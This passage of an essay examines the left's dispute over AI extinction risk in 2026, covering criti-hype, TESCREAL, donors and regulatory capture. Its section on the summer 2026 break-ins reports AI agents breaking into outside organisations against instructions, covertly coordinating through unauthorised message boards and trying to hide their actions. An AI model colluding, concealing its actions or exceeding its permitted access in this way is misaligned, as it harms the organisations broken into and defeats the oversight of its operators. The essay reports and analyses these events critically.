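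The parrot argument gives people a good reason not to trust a chatbot merely because it writes well. But unreliability is not a good reason to feel safe. When Gebru calls these systems unreliable, she means that companies oversell them. *The Left Is Right About AI* (2026), in The American Conservative, quotes the columnist Ezra Klein as saying "the AIs are not acting reliably," by which he means that they threaten the digital systems on which everything else depends. Gebru and Klein could be describing the same flaw, and how much it matters depends largely on what people let the software control.

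### Criti-hype and *The AI Con*

Skeptics who think AI is only autocomplete have to explain why so many well-informed people fear it. One explanation is "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps those who sell it. Leigh Phillips describes the idea in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), but disagrees with those who apply it to extinction. Suppose a company claims that its product can do a lawyer's work, and a critic warns that the product will put every lawyer out of a job. The critic sees this as a harm, but still reinforces the company's message to investors that the product works.

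Bender applied this reasoning to extinction in 2023, when she wrote on Mastodon that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", because software that could take over the world must be something amazing, as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop the point in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which calls artificial intelligence a con that lines someone's pockets. Its chapter on extinction describes "Doomers" and "Boosters" as two sides of the same coin. Both, it says, believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people make the right choices. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) reprints this passage, along with the book's judgment that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or "even nonexistent".

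The description fits Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, almost perfectly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping AI is "infeasible and undesirable", that AI is surpassing humans in one domain after another, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The description is a bad fit for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and for supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence, who presumably think it neither inevitable nor beneficial.

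Calling a warning criti-hype also doesn't help establish whether it is false. Criti-hype is exaggerated by definition, so anyone who uses the word must first show that the technology is weaker than the warning implies. If it isn't, the warning is ordinary criticism. A warning can also be true even if somebody profits from it, just as a drug company can make money from publicity about a disease that really is spreading.

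*The AI Con* also claims that AI won't replace people's jobs but will make them much worse. Kagan-Kans finds such claims baffling, because critics seem to think that bosses are replacing workers with a machine that can't do the work. But bosses can do that, and the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow says they are firing productive people and installing "janky AI". Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, opens a podcast by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". An employer who believes the sales pitch can do a lot of harm with a poor product. This argument works for jobs but not for extinction, because a machine would have to be very good at taking power from humanity to succeed.

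### Kagan-Kans and Merchant

Kagan-Kans thinks that the left has lost its say on AI by treating language models as autocomplete. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, the New York Review of Books and n+1, all describing the models as machines that predict or rearrange text without thought. He compares their frequent use of "just" and "only" to an old argument that carbon dioxide can't matter much to the climate because it makes up 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. In both cases, he says, people mistake a description of a mechanism for proof that it is insignificant. He attributes the left's view partly to where researchers work. Those who expect rapid progress have tended to leave academia for industry, which has the computing power, and the left listens mainly to the academics who stayed.

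Kagan-Kans relies on four magazines and some social media posts rather than a survey of the left, and he names exceptions, including Bernie Sanders. His best evidence is n+1's failed forecast in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released notably stronger models within weeks.

AI continued to improve in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In November it reported that the company's AI was getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,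 and most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, not from AI working alone. The developer also found Anthropic's products getting worse at real work over roughly the same period, and went back to the previous version of Claude. A doubling on well-specified tasks at one company is far short of superintelligence, but it is very hard to reconcile with the claim that AI progress has stalled.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant soon replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He looks at political results, whereas Kagan-Kans looks at the views in left-wing magazines. Polls show that more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic. Campaigners have often succeeded in stopping data centres, and majorities in states such as New York, Colorado and California have supported proposals to regulate AI. The public cheered the actors and screenwriters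 who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Merchant admits that executives deserve some of the credit, since they keep announcing that they will automate the world's jobs. He suspects that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of a debate they are losing.

Both men could be right, since a movement can win fights over data centres and still be wrong about the software they run. Merchant doesn't hold the crudest version of the autocomplete view. He told the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that he wouldn't call AI useless and that few people dispute that it can write code. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, calls Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sides with the left's critics.

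Kagan-Kans's belief that the right is more alert to AI's dangers has held up less well. By September, a senior editor at The American Conservative was complaining of a "developing right-wing consensus" that AI doomerism is "dumb if not dastardly".

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for developing and sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents took part. According to The Nation, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a test, but they set up message boards without permission and used them to coordinate the attack. They tried to hide what they had done, and left tens of thousands of messages. Jacobin adds that they had explicit instructions not to go onto the web.

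Other companies then reported their own incidents, which KTVU lists in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported one break-in and Google reported three, all during security tests.

OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers, so they can't simply have repeated a published attack. A phone's autocomplete can't do anything like that. Bender could still say that the agents were recombining patterns in their training data, but recombining patterns is dangerous if it can find new ways into other people's computers.

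Even so, the break-ins are a long way from human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to physical systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The July agents tried to hide their actions, but did so badly.

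People who fear a loss of control see the July break-in as an early, clumsy case of what they have been predicting. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her reasons are that later swarms may hide their tracks better and that companies may keep quiet, so the next warning might be less clear. Those are good reasons to act early, but she describes the percentage as a feeling, and nobody can measure how close a takeover is.

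Critics of the extinction warning blame negligence for incidents that others describe as AI going rogue. Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue", which they say dispels the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass responsibility along until no one holds it. Talk of what a machine might decide to do, they argue, draws public attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. Both OpenAI and Meta gave these critics evidence. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, and Meta attributed its own incident to a misconfiguration.

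The two readings are less opposed than they sound. When a company's software does what the company has forbidden and the company doesn't notice, it has both lost control of the software and been negligent. The disagreement is about whether a careful company would have been safe. If it would, existing negligence law might be nearly enough, and one could worry much less about how capable the agents become. If even careful companies can't contain more capable agents, somebody has to limit the agents. What happened in July can't settle this, because OpenAI wasn't careful. Four rival companies had similar incidents, which might mean that containment is difficult, or only that the whole industry is careless.

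Some on the left accept the frightening account of what happened in July but still think the main danger lies elsewhere. The journalist Chris Hedges says that the agents broke out and secretly colluded, but in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* he names the "military-contracting capitalists" behind AI as the greatest risk, and he fears them more because the technology is powerful.

### The September essays

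Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, two months after the break-in, publicly divided the left. On 17 September, Phillips argued in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, that the danger was real and that organised labour and state regulation should confront it together. Phillips conceded that people had heard false alarms before, about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, and a particle accelerator creating black holes, but replied that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" isn't that there are no wolves. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks past false alarms settle the matter, but the article has to rely on the break-ins to show that the danger is real this time.

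The Nation, one of the magazines in which Kagan-Kans had found the autocomplete view, now told its readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. It scorned progressives who had dismissed the break-ins as marketing. It also warned that a criminal could direct a similar swarm at a government website or a water plant, an argument that should appeal even to people who don't believe in a machine takeover.

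The British socialist Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI could kill literally everyone. "What's the mechanism?" he wrote. "A robot sets up a secret lab where it makes a deadly virus?" He meant it as a joke, but Goedecke, who has written a guide to these arguments for newcomers, ranks an engineered virus as the most plausible mechanism. That doesn't make it likely, and Robinson can reasonably ask how software would get from a break-in to a working biological weapon and then to the death of everyone. Most short versions of the extinction argument leave out those stages.

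Bender, Hanna and Decca Muldowney published their reading list for anxious friends on the same day as Phillips's article. It accuses policymakers of falling for the big technology companies' narrative, and it includes an interview in which Gebru tells WIRED that the doom talk is a distraction. Much of the list is about where the fear of AI comes from and who holds it. That background may be useful to readers, but the fear could still be justified even if its history is disreputable.

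The essay in Prospect makes the fullest case against the warnings. It traces the story of the rebellious machine through *Frankenstein* and the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". It argues that "artificial general intelligence" is a scientifically meaningless assortment of abilities that happen to be measurable and commercially useful. It says AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as predicting protein shapes. It also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth on why people see consciousness in a chatbot that has none.

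Much of this misses the extinction argument, which doesn't depend on a machine being conscious or having every human ability. The essay also accepts that AI "has the potential to wreak havoc" in the hands of malign people, who might use it to disrupt essential parts of the internet or even, though with practical difficulty, to help build a biological weapon. If AI is powerful enough for that, the remaining disagreement is over whether it could do such things without a malign person in charge. In July, some AI systems had just broken into a company against instructions, which is some evidence that it could.

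### Marketing and the companies' pauses

Merchant called the warnings a sales technique in 2023, when he discussed his newspaper column "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be" with the podcaster Justin Hendrix. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". This idea can be partly tested, because a company that issues warnings as advertising should be glad to publicise its products' dangers and should avoid warnings that cost it money.

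Events over the summer counted against the first prediction. KTVU reports that Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Reuters revealed, before OpenAI did, that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki. When OpenAI confirmed a raid on a store of code, it insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". The Nation also questions how an employee who attacks a company as he leaves could be marketing it.

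Both leading companies have delayed new models, which costs them revenue and is therefore better evidence of real worry than an essay is. Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the second leading company to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns among its own researchers. These delays aren't conclusive evidence, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" can also make people want it more, and sceptics remember that OpenAI said much the same about a far weaker model in 2019.

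The best-known halt came from Anthropic on 30 November. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a trained model consists of) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). He adds that no incident lay behind the decision. Smaller-scale research continued, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Common Dreams later described the halt more broadly than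 Amodei did, as an end to work on the company's most advanced models for fear of losing control of them.

Fear of losing control does explain another of Anthropic's measures. After it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making the next one more capable. Amodei wants to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can follow, and he is asking for a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference between the two periods to pressure from investors and competitors.

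Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's delay of pretraining as marketing, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company released one major model in September and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The essay appeared eleven days after that listing, which raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic had also called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In February, the company had dropped its promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, according to Firstpost.

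The dropped promise is the most damaging item on this list because it shows Anthropic giving up a commitment that might have become expensive. The timing is weaker evidence, because Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any statement would have fallen close to one or the other. Its share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, but that isn't useful evidence either, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

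Anthropic's prospectus is harder to explain as marketing. In it, on 26 October, a month before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies do fill that part of a prospectus with bad news, but a false statement there can have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The delay was therefore probably real, and Anthropic expected it to have some commercial cost. This suggests that the fear is at least partly sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

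Some of the people who fear AI most were no more impressed than the sceptics. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the delay was "safety-washing" by a company that had perhaps just finished a round of pretraining and was due a break anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's highest standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could quite easily answer the complaint about the delay's timing by saying publicly when pretraining starts.

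## Distrust of the people and money behind AI safety

People who accept that Anthropic was sincerely worried when it delayed its model can still distrust the movement its founders got that concern from. Much of the left's hostility is toward the movement's philosophy, its donors, the laws it asks for and the kind of people who join it. Critics usually make these complaints together, but each needs its own evidence. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, for example, doesn't show that the movement descends from eugenics.

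### Transhumanism and eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they argue drive the pursuit of general AI. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing and death. Extropianism was a Californian form of transhumanism in the 1990s. Singularitarianism is the expectation that machine intelligence will abruptly transform history, and modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Rationalism refers to the online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism, which is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority of our time.

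Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday in April 2024. One of their arguments is about engineering and doesn't depend on history. Engineers normally decide what a machine is for and then test whether it does that safely. Nobody can do this for artificial general intelligence, because a system meant for everything has no specification to test it against. Gebru and Torres argue that rich companies still treat such a system as an obvious goal because the companies inherited that goal from eugenics.

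The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism, which aims to improve individuals with drugs, genes and machines, as a second wave of eugenics. The first wave aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They say transhumanism's heirs now hope for a utopia of superior, perhaps digital, beings and still rank people by intelligence, with the same racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people as the early eugenicists.

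Some of the personal links are easy to confirm. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list, and DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. The habit of ranking people also appears in AI research. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement that also claimed that racial groups differ in average IQ. They removed the reference after critics noticed it.

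But a movement's intellectual ancestry is weak evidence of what its members believe today. James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory in 2023, when Gebru and Torres were already promoting it, and pointed out that socialists share the same ancestry. Many British socialists of the early twentieth century supported eugenics, yet few people would conclude that the welfare state is a eugenic project. The historian Jill Lepore, interviewed by Hedges, connects Silicon Valley's elite to other influences, including science fiction, comic books and the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to govern in place of politicians.

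The profit motive can explain much of the interest in building general AI without any ideology. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* calls a compliant general AI "the worker capitalists dream of", since it would need no wages or bathroom breaks and would never join a union. An investor can want that without any interest in colonising the galaxy. Martin Hart-Landsberg puts more weight on belief in *Tech Billionaires, the AI Threat, and Resistance* (2026), published in the socialist Monthly Review, where he describes Silicon Valley's oligarchs as embracing transhumanist ideologies that celebrate individualism and technological advancement above all else. Both motives are probably at work, and they would be hard to separate in someone who expects AI to bring him both immortality and enormous wealth.

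The label's main weakness is that it covers people who want opposite things, so we can't predict which laws someone will support just from knowing that they are a transhumanist. Yudkowsky is a transhumanist and wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Sam Altman, whose company is trying to build it, has also held transhumanist hopes. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded into the cloud, and he has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to make this possible, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

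Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they describe what some AI builders hope for. A passage reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) argues that if all future people were uploaded minds, our species would have disappeared, and that many "TESCREALists", including Altman, wouldn't object so long as intelligence continued. It calls them "extinction neutralists" at the very least. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to take extinction seriously, which is a problem for critics who cite the same ideology as a reason to dismiss the subject.

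### Donors and employers

Effective altruists pay for much of the work on extinction risk done outside AI companies, but they have had ties to those companies almost since the companies were founded. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

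Nobody hid these ties, but disclosing them doesn't make anyone independent. A funder with relatives, friends and grants inside a company will find it harder to conclude that the company shouldn't exist. Evaluators with ties to AI companies face the same difficulty. METR, which examined Anthropic's research from the inside in 2026, grew out of a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. Progressives who have spent years criticizing the revolving door between banks and their regulators are unlikely to ignore this one. People who have never worked on large models would have trouble evaluating them, though.

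Bankman-Fried damaged the movement's reputation more than any of this. As a student, he followed advice from William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, to do a lot of good by earning a fortune and giving it away. MacAskill later advised Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His companies had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and bankruptcy administrators sold that stake for about $1.3 billion.

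Some critics concluded that a philosophy which judges acts by their consequences will excuse theft for a good enough cause. MacAskill replied that he and others had always warned against doing harm for the greater good. The economist Tyler Cowen made a more damaging point, that the people around the Future Fund specialised in predicting remote threats to civilisation but failed to predict the one to their own fund. That failure is a fair reason to discount their forecasts, but not the steps of the extinction argument, which outsiders can examine for themselves.

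There is also evidence that ties to the movement don't make people obedient to the industry. Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Staff and investors got him reinstated within five days, so the movement seems to have had less power over OpenAI than its early grant might suggest. A few months later Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. In September 2026 Jacobin published Leigh Phillips's appeal to the left not to demonise such whistleblowers as "tech bros".

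### Regulatory capture

Large companies can use safety rules against smaller ones because much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. If a law required tests that cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The larger company can also afford to send staff to the committees that write the technical standards. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that big companies were stoking fear of extinction to burden their open-source competitors with regulation.

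A cost threshold removes much of this problem. The Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would never have had to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which doesn't fit the suspicion that the law was written to benefit the largest companies. Small firms did have one serious complaint. Many of them build on models that Meta gives away, and Meta might stop releasing them if it became liable for what others did with them.

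Companies can also capture politics by preventing rules, and the evidence for this is better. Altman asked for regulation in 2023, but TIME then reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars to elect politicians of both parties who have signalled that they will oppose tighter regulation. Faiz Shakir, a longtime adviser to Bernie Sanders, told the magazine that Democrats keep quiet because the industry has let everybody know "they're coming after you". This is consistent with Gebru's charge that executives want to police themselves, but hard to reconcile with the theory that the industry as a whole is using warnings of extinction to get itself regulated.

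Whether a measure favours the leading AI companies depends on its terms. A short pause could help them by stopping competitors from catching up. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed, inshe.tv reports, that AI be treated like medicines, so that a company must prove a product safe to an independent state regulator before release. That would raise the cost of entering the market, as drug trials do, but few people would allow untested drugs to help small drug companies. A permanent ban on superintelligence is the hardest measure to explain as regulatory capture, because it forbids what the biggest companies are raising money to build. An essay in Common Dreams makes the same point from the left, saying the industry treats superintelligence as "a business plan".

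### Sex, race and class

Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveys effective altruists, found in 2022 that about two-thirds of its respondents were men, about three-quarters were white, and most had been to university. More than two-thirds placed themselves left of centre, so the left's quarrel with effective altruism is partly with other people on the left. Respondents chose to take part, and many work on global poverty or farm animals, so the figures are only a rough guide to people in AI safety. The figures also don't cover respondents' family backgrounds, which would matter for a claim about class.

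Two controversies in early 2023 made the people behind AI safety look worse. In January Bostrom published an apology for an email he sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a student. In it he claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but he declined to say whether genes contribute to group differences in ability, saying this wasn't his field. Many readers found that refusal worse than the old email. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford opened an investigation, and Bostrom later reported that the university had accepted his apology as sincere and did not consider him a racist. In February TIME published accounts by several women of sexual harassment and abuse in the effective altruism community.

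The makeup of a field affects which dangers its members notice. Joy Buolamwini began studying face recognition after a program failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. A lab of white men might have used the same program for years without noticing the fault. Similarly, a field of well-paid technologists may overlook ways of losing control of AI that begin in a welfare office. This doesn't mean that only white men worry about extinction. Sanders cites a poll in which 73 per cent of Americans feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and most of them presumably have no connection to effective altruism.

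An essay in Common Dreams goes further and argues that the idea of superintelligence is itself biased. It says centuries of capitalism have taught people to hear "smart" as "good at extraction", so the nightmare of a superintelligent machine is "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up". That could well explain why such machines frighten people, but the portrait could equally be accurate if companies train the machines and reward them for winning.

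### AlgorithmWatch's refusal

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, has given fuller reasons than most organisations for rejecting the longtermist agenda. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to how longtermists compare the future with the present. They don't deny that AI carries long-term risks, and they accept that future people matter.

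Suppose a hundred trillion people could live in the future, and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, the project saves 100 million lives. By this calculation, it outweighs a hospital or anyone's right not to be arrested because of a facial recognition error, and if its benefit looks too small, one can always assume a larger future. Loi and colleagues say this is why talks between the two fields fail. In their view, the two kinds of work could inform each other in principle, but a method that always puts the far future first is "designed to override" every present concern.

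This seems right as a criticism of strong longtermism, but it doesn't refute the extinction warning, which doesn't depend on future generations. About eight billion people are alive now, and a 1 per cent chance of killing all of them means an expected 80 million deaths. Someone who gives future people no moral weight would still want to prevent that. AlgorithmWatch also wants a morality of rights, in which benefits to some people can't simply outweigh violations of others' basic rights, but killing everyone would violate everyone's rights.

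So much depends on whether 1 per cent is roughly right, and here Loi and colleagues have a better objection. Unlike the probability of heads, which comes from tossing coins many times, the probability of superintelligence comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened. Putting their answers into a formula makes them look more solid than they are. But nobody can plan for unprecedented events without guesses of this kind, and Loi and colleagues make one themselves. They describe a route to collapse in which human rights violations lead to the erosion of democracy, which leaves governments unable to cooperate against existential threats. They call this route "comparably plausible" to misaligned AI, though they admit that their suspicion of a bias against such complicated routes needs empirical research.

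They also accuse longtermists of technological determinism, the assumption that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides. Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build general AI is a good example. They cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME as a pessimistic version, but it doesn't fit the charge, since he was demanding that governments shut the work down.

The last part of their case is about influence. They report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure taken from a 2023 LessWrong post, and that one of its fellowships placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators in charge of the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI. Loi and colleagues think this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. It does demonstrate access, but their position paper doesn't identify anything Heinrich did differently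 because of Katz. Heinrich had also helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which better explains why the Senate's leader chose him.

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. They overlook the possibility that frightened governments will ban the product. They also say that longtermism and effective altruism align well with the political activity of the current American administration. But the administration's own AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent human-level AI harmful.

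AlgorithmWatch proposes instead to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights before anyone uses them, to test chatbots for election misinformation, as it has done in Germany and Switzerland, and to report on data centres and the workers who train AI. It is willing to borrow forecasting methods where they serve justice and autonomy. It also promises "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but doesn't say which of these would contain a system that its own makers can't control. An organisation may reasonably leave that problem to others, but it is harder to justify calling their work on it a distraction.

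### When the messenger matters

Who makes an argument has no bearing on its truth when the audience can check the premises. Bostrom's character, for example, doesn't affect whether a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, and a reader could find any flaw in the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. The same is true of claims about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which left records that the victim and outside investigators could examine.

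Who makes a claim matters when people have to take it on trust. Only Anthropic and the outsiders it gives access to can see most of the evidence about how fast its unreleased models improve, and a claim that the chance of extinction exceeds 10 per cent is largely the speaker's own judgment. In such cases it makes sense to ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

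Suppose I think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. If a researcher who is three times as likely to raise the alarm about a dangerous model as about a safe one raises it, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. If the alarm comes instead from a salesman who would have raised it in either case, the odds stay at 1 to 19, because his warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. People who dismiss extinction risk *because* executives talk about it mistakenly treat such a warning as evidence of safety.

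The number of people who warn of extinction can mislead in the same way. A second independent researcher with the same record would raise the probability to about 32 per cent, but one who only repeats what the first told her would not raise it. This gives real weight to the complaints about money and membership. If hundreds of people who warn of extinction read the same books, posted on the same forums and took grants from the same donor, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. A donor can also decide which premises get studied, so the public hears a lopsided selection of arguments even when each one can be checked.

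Testimony counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interest. At the Vatican in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah acknowledged that AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Wagman, 2026). His colleague Dario Amodei has named AI companies as a source of risk and said that people like him shouldn't decide the technology's future. These admissions go against Anthropic's interest less than they appear to, because the company sells itself as the careful one. Kokotajlo's resignation, which he expected to cost him a fortune, is better evidence of sincerity, though it doesn't show that he is right.

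Distrust of AI companies applies to their reassurances as well as their warnings. In his Senate speech of 2 December, Sanders said that critics who call him an alarmist are asking the public to rely on the decency and honesty of the billionaires who own the AI companies, according to Common Dreams. This is unfair to Gebru, who trusts those billionaires less than Sanders does. But it is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a company's warnings because the company is greedy, yet believes the company when it says its products are under control.

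### Sanders in The Atlantic

In October 2026 Sanders used the critique of transhumanism to argue for stopping superintelligence. His column in The Atlantic opened by asking whether human beings should remain in control of the planet or give way to a new dominant species. Desde Abajo's *No dejemos que las grandes tecnologías dicten el camino de la humanidad* (2026) gives much of the argument in Spanish. It says that some of the richest men in the world believe they can create a superior species and are spending billions of dollars on it. It traces this belief to transhumanism, once a fringe ideology in Silicon Valley.

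Most of the evidence is the executives' own words. Altman wrote in 2017 that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", and that people could either fade away after starting up digital intelligence or merge with it. Elon Musk wrote on X in October that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a fine result for humanity, which he called a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed afterwards. Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, then agreed that it should. In April, Hayward (2026) cited that hesitation in *Bernie Sanders, America’s unlikely AI oracle* as a sign that the industry's owners don't much like their own species.

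The quotations vary in how well they support Sanders's argument. Altman's come closest, although he was recommending the merger as a way to survive, and in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Thiel did say yes in the end. He also thinks technology has stagnated, as AlgorithmWatch's paper notes, so he is an odd choice to represent belief in a coming machine age. The column includes Amodei because he is open to the idea that AI models might be conscious. That view concerns what people might owe to machines, and someone can hold it without wanting machines to take over.

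Sanders takes these men at their word about the future of the species, which is in some tension with his telling the Senate not to rely on their honesty. He could reply that people rarely lie to sound indifferent to human survival. He also points to their actions. Musk's company Neuralink is developing brain implants to achieve a "symbiosis" with AI, and Thiel has moved to Argentina, whose president has called for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents.

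Sanders then cites polls in which 91 per cent of Americans say that AI needs safeguards and 74 per cent distrust the heads of AI companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ може загрожувати людству*. He also cites Pope Leo XIV, who insisted in his first encyclical, published in May, that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. Thiel, he reports, called the pope an agent of the Chinese communists. Sanders ends the column by demanding an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, the measures in a bill that he and the Texas congressman Greg Casar had announced in September.

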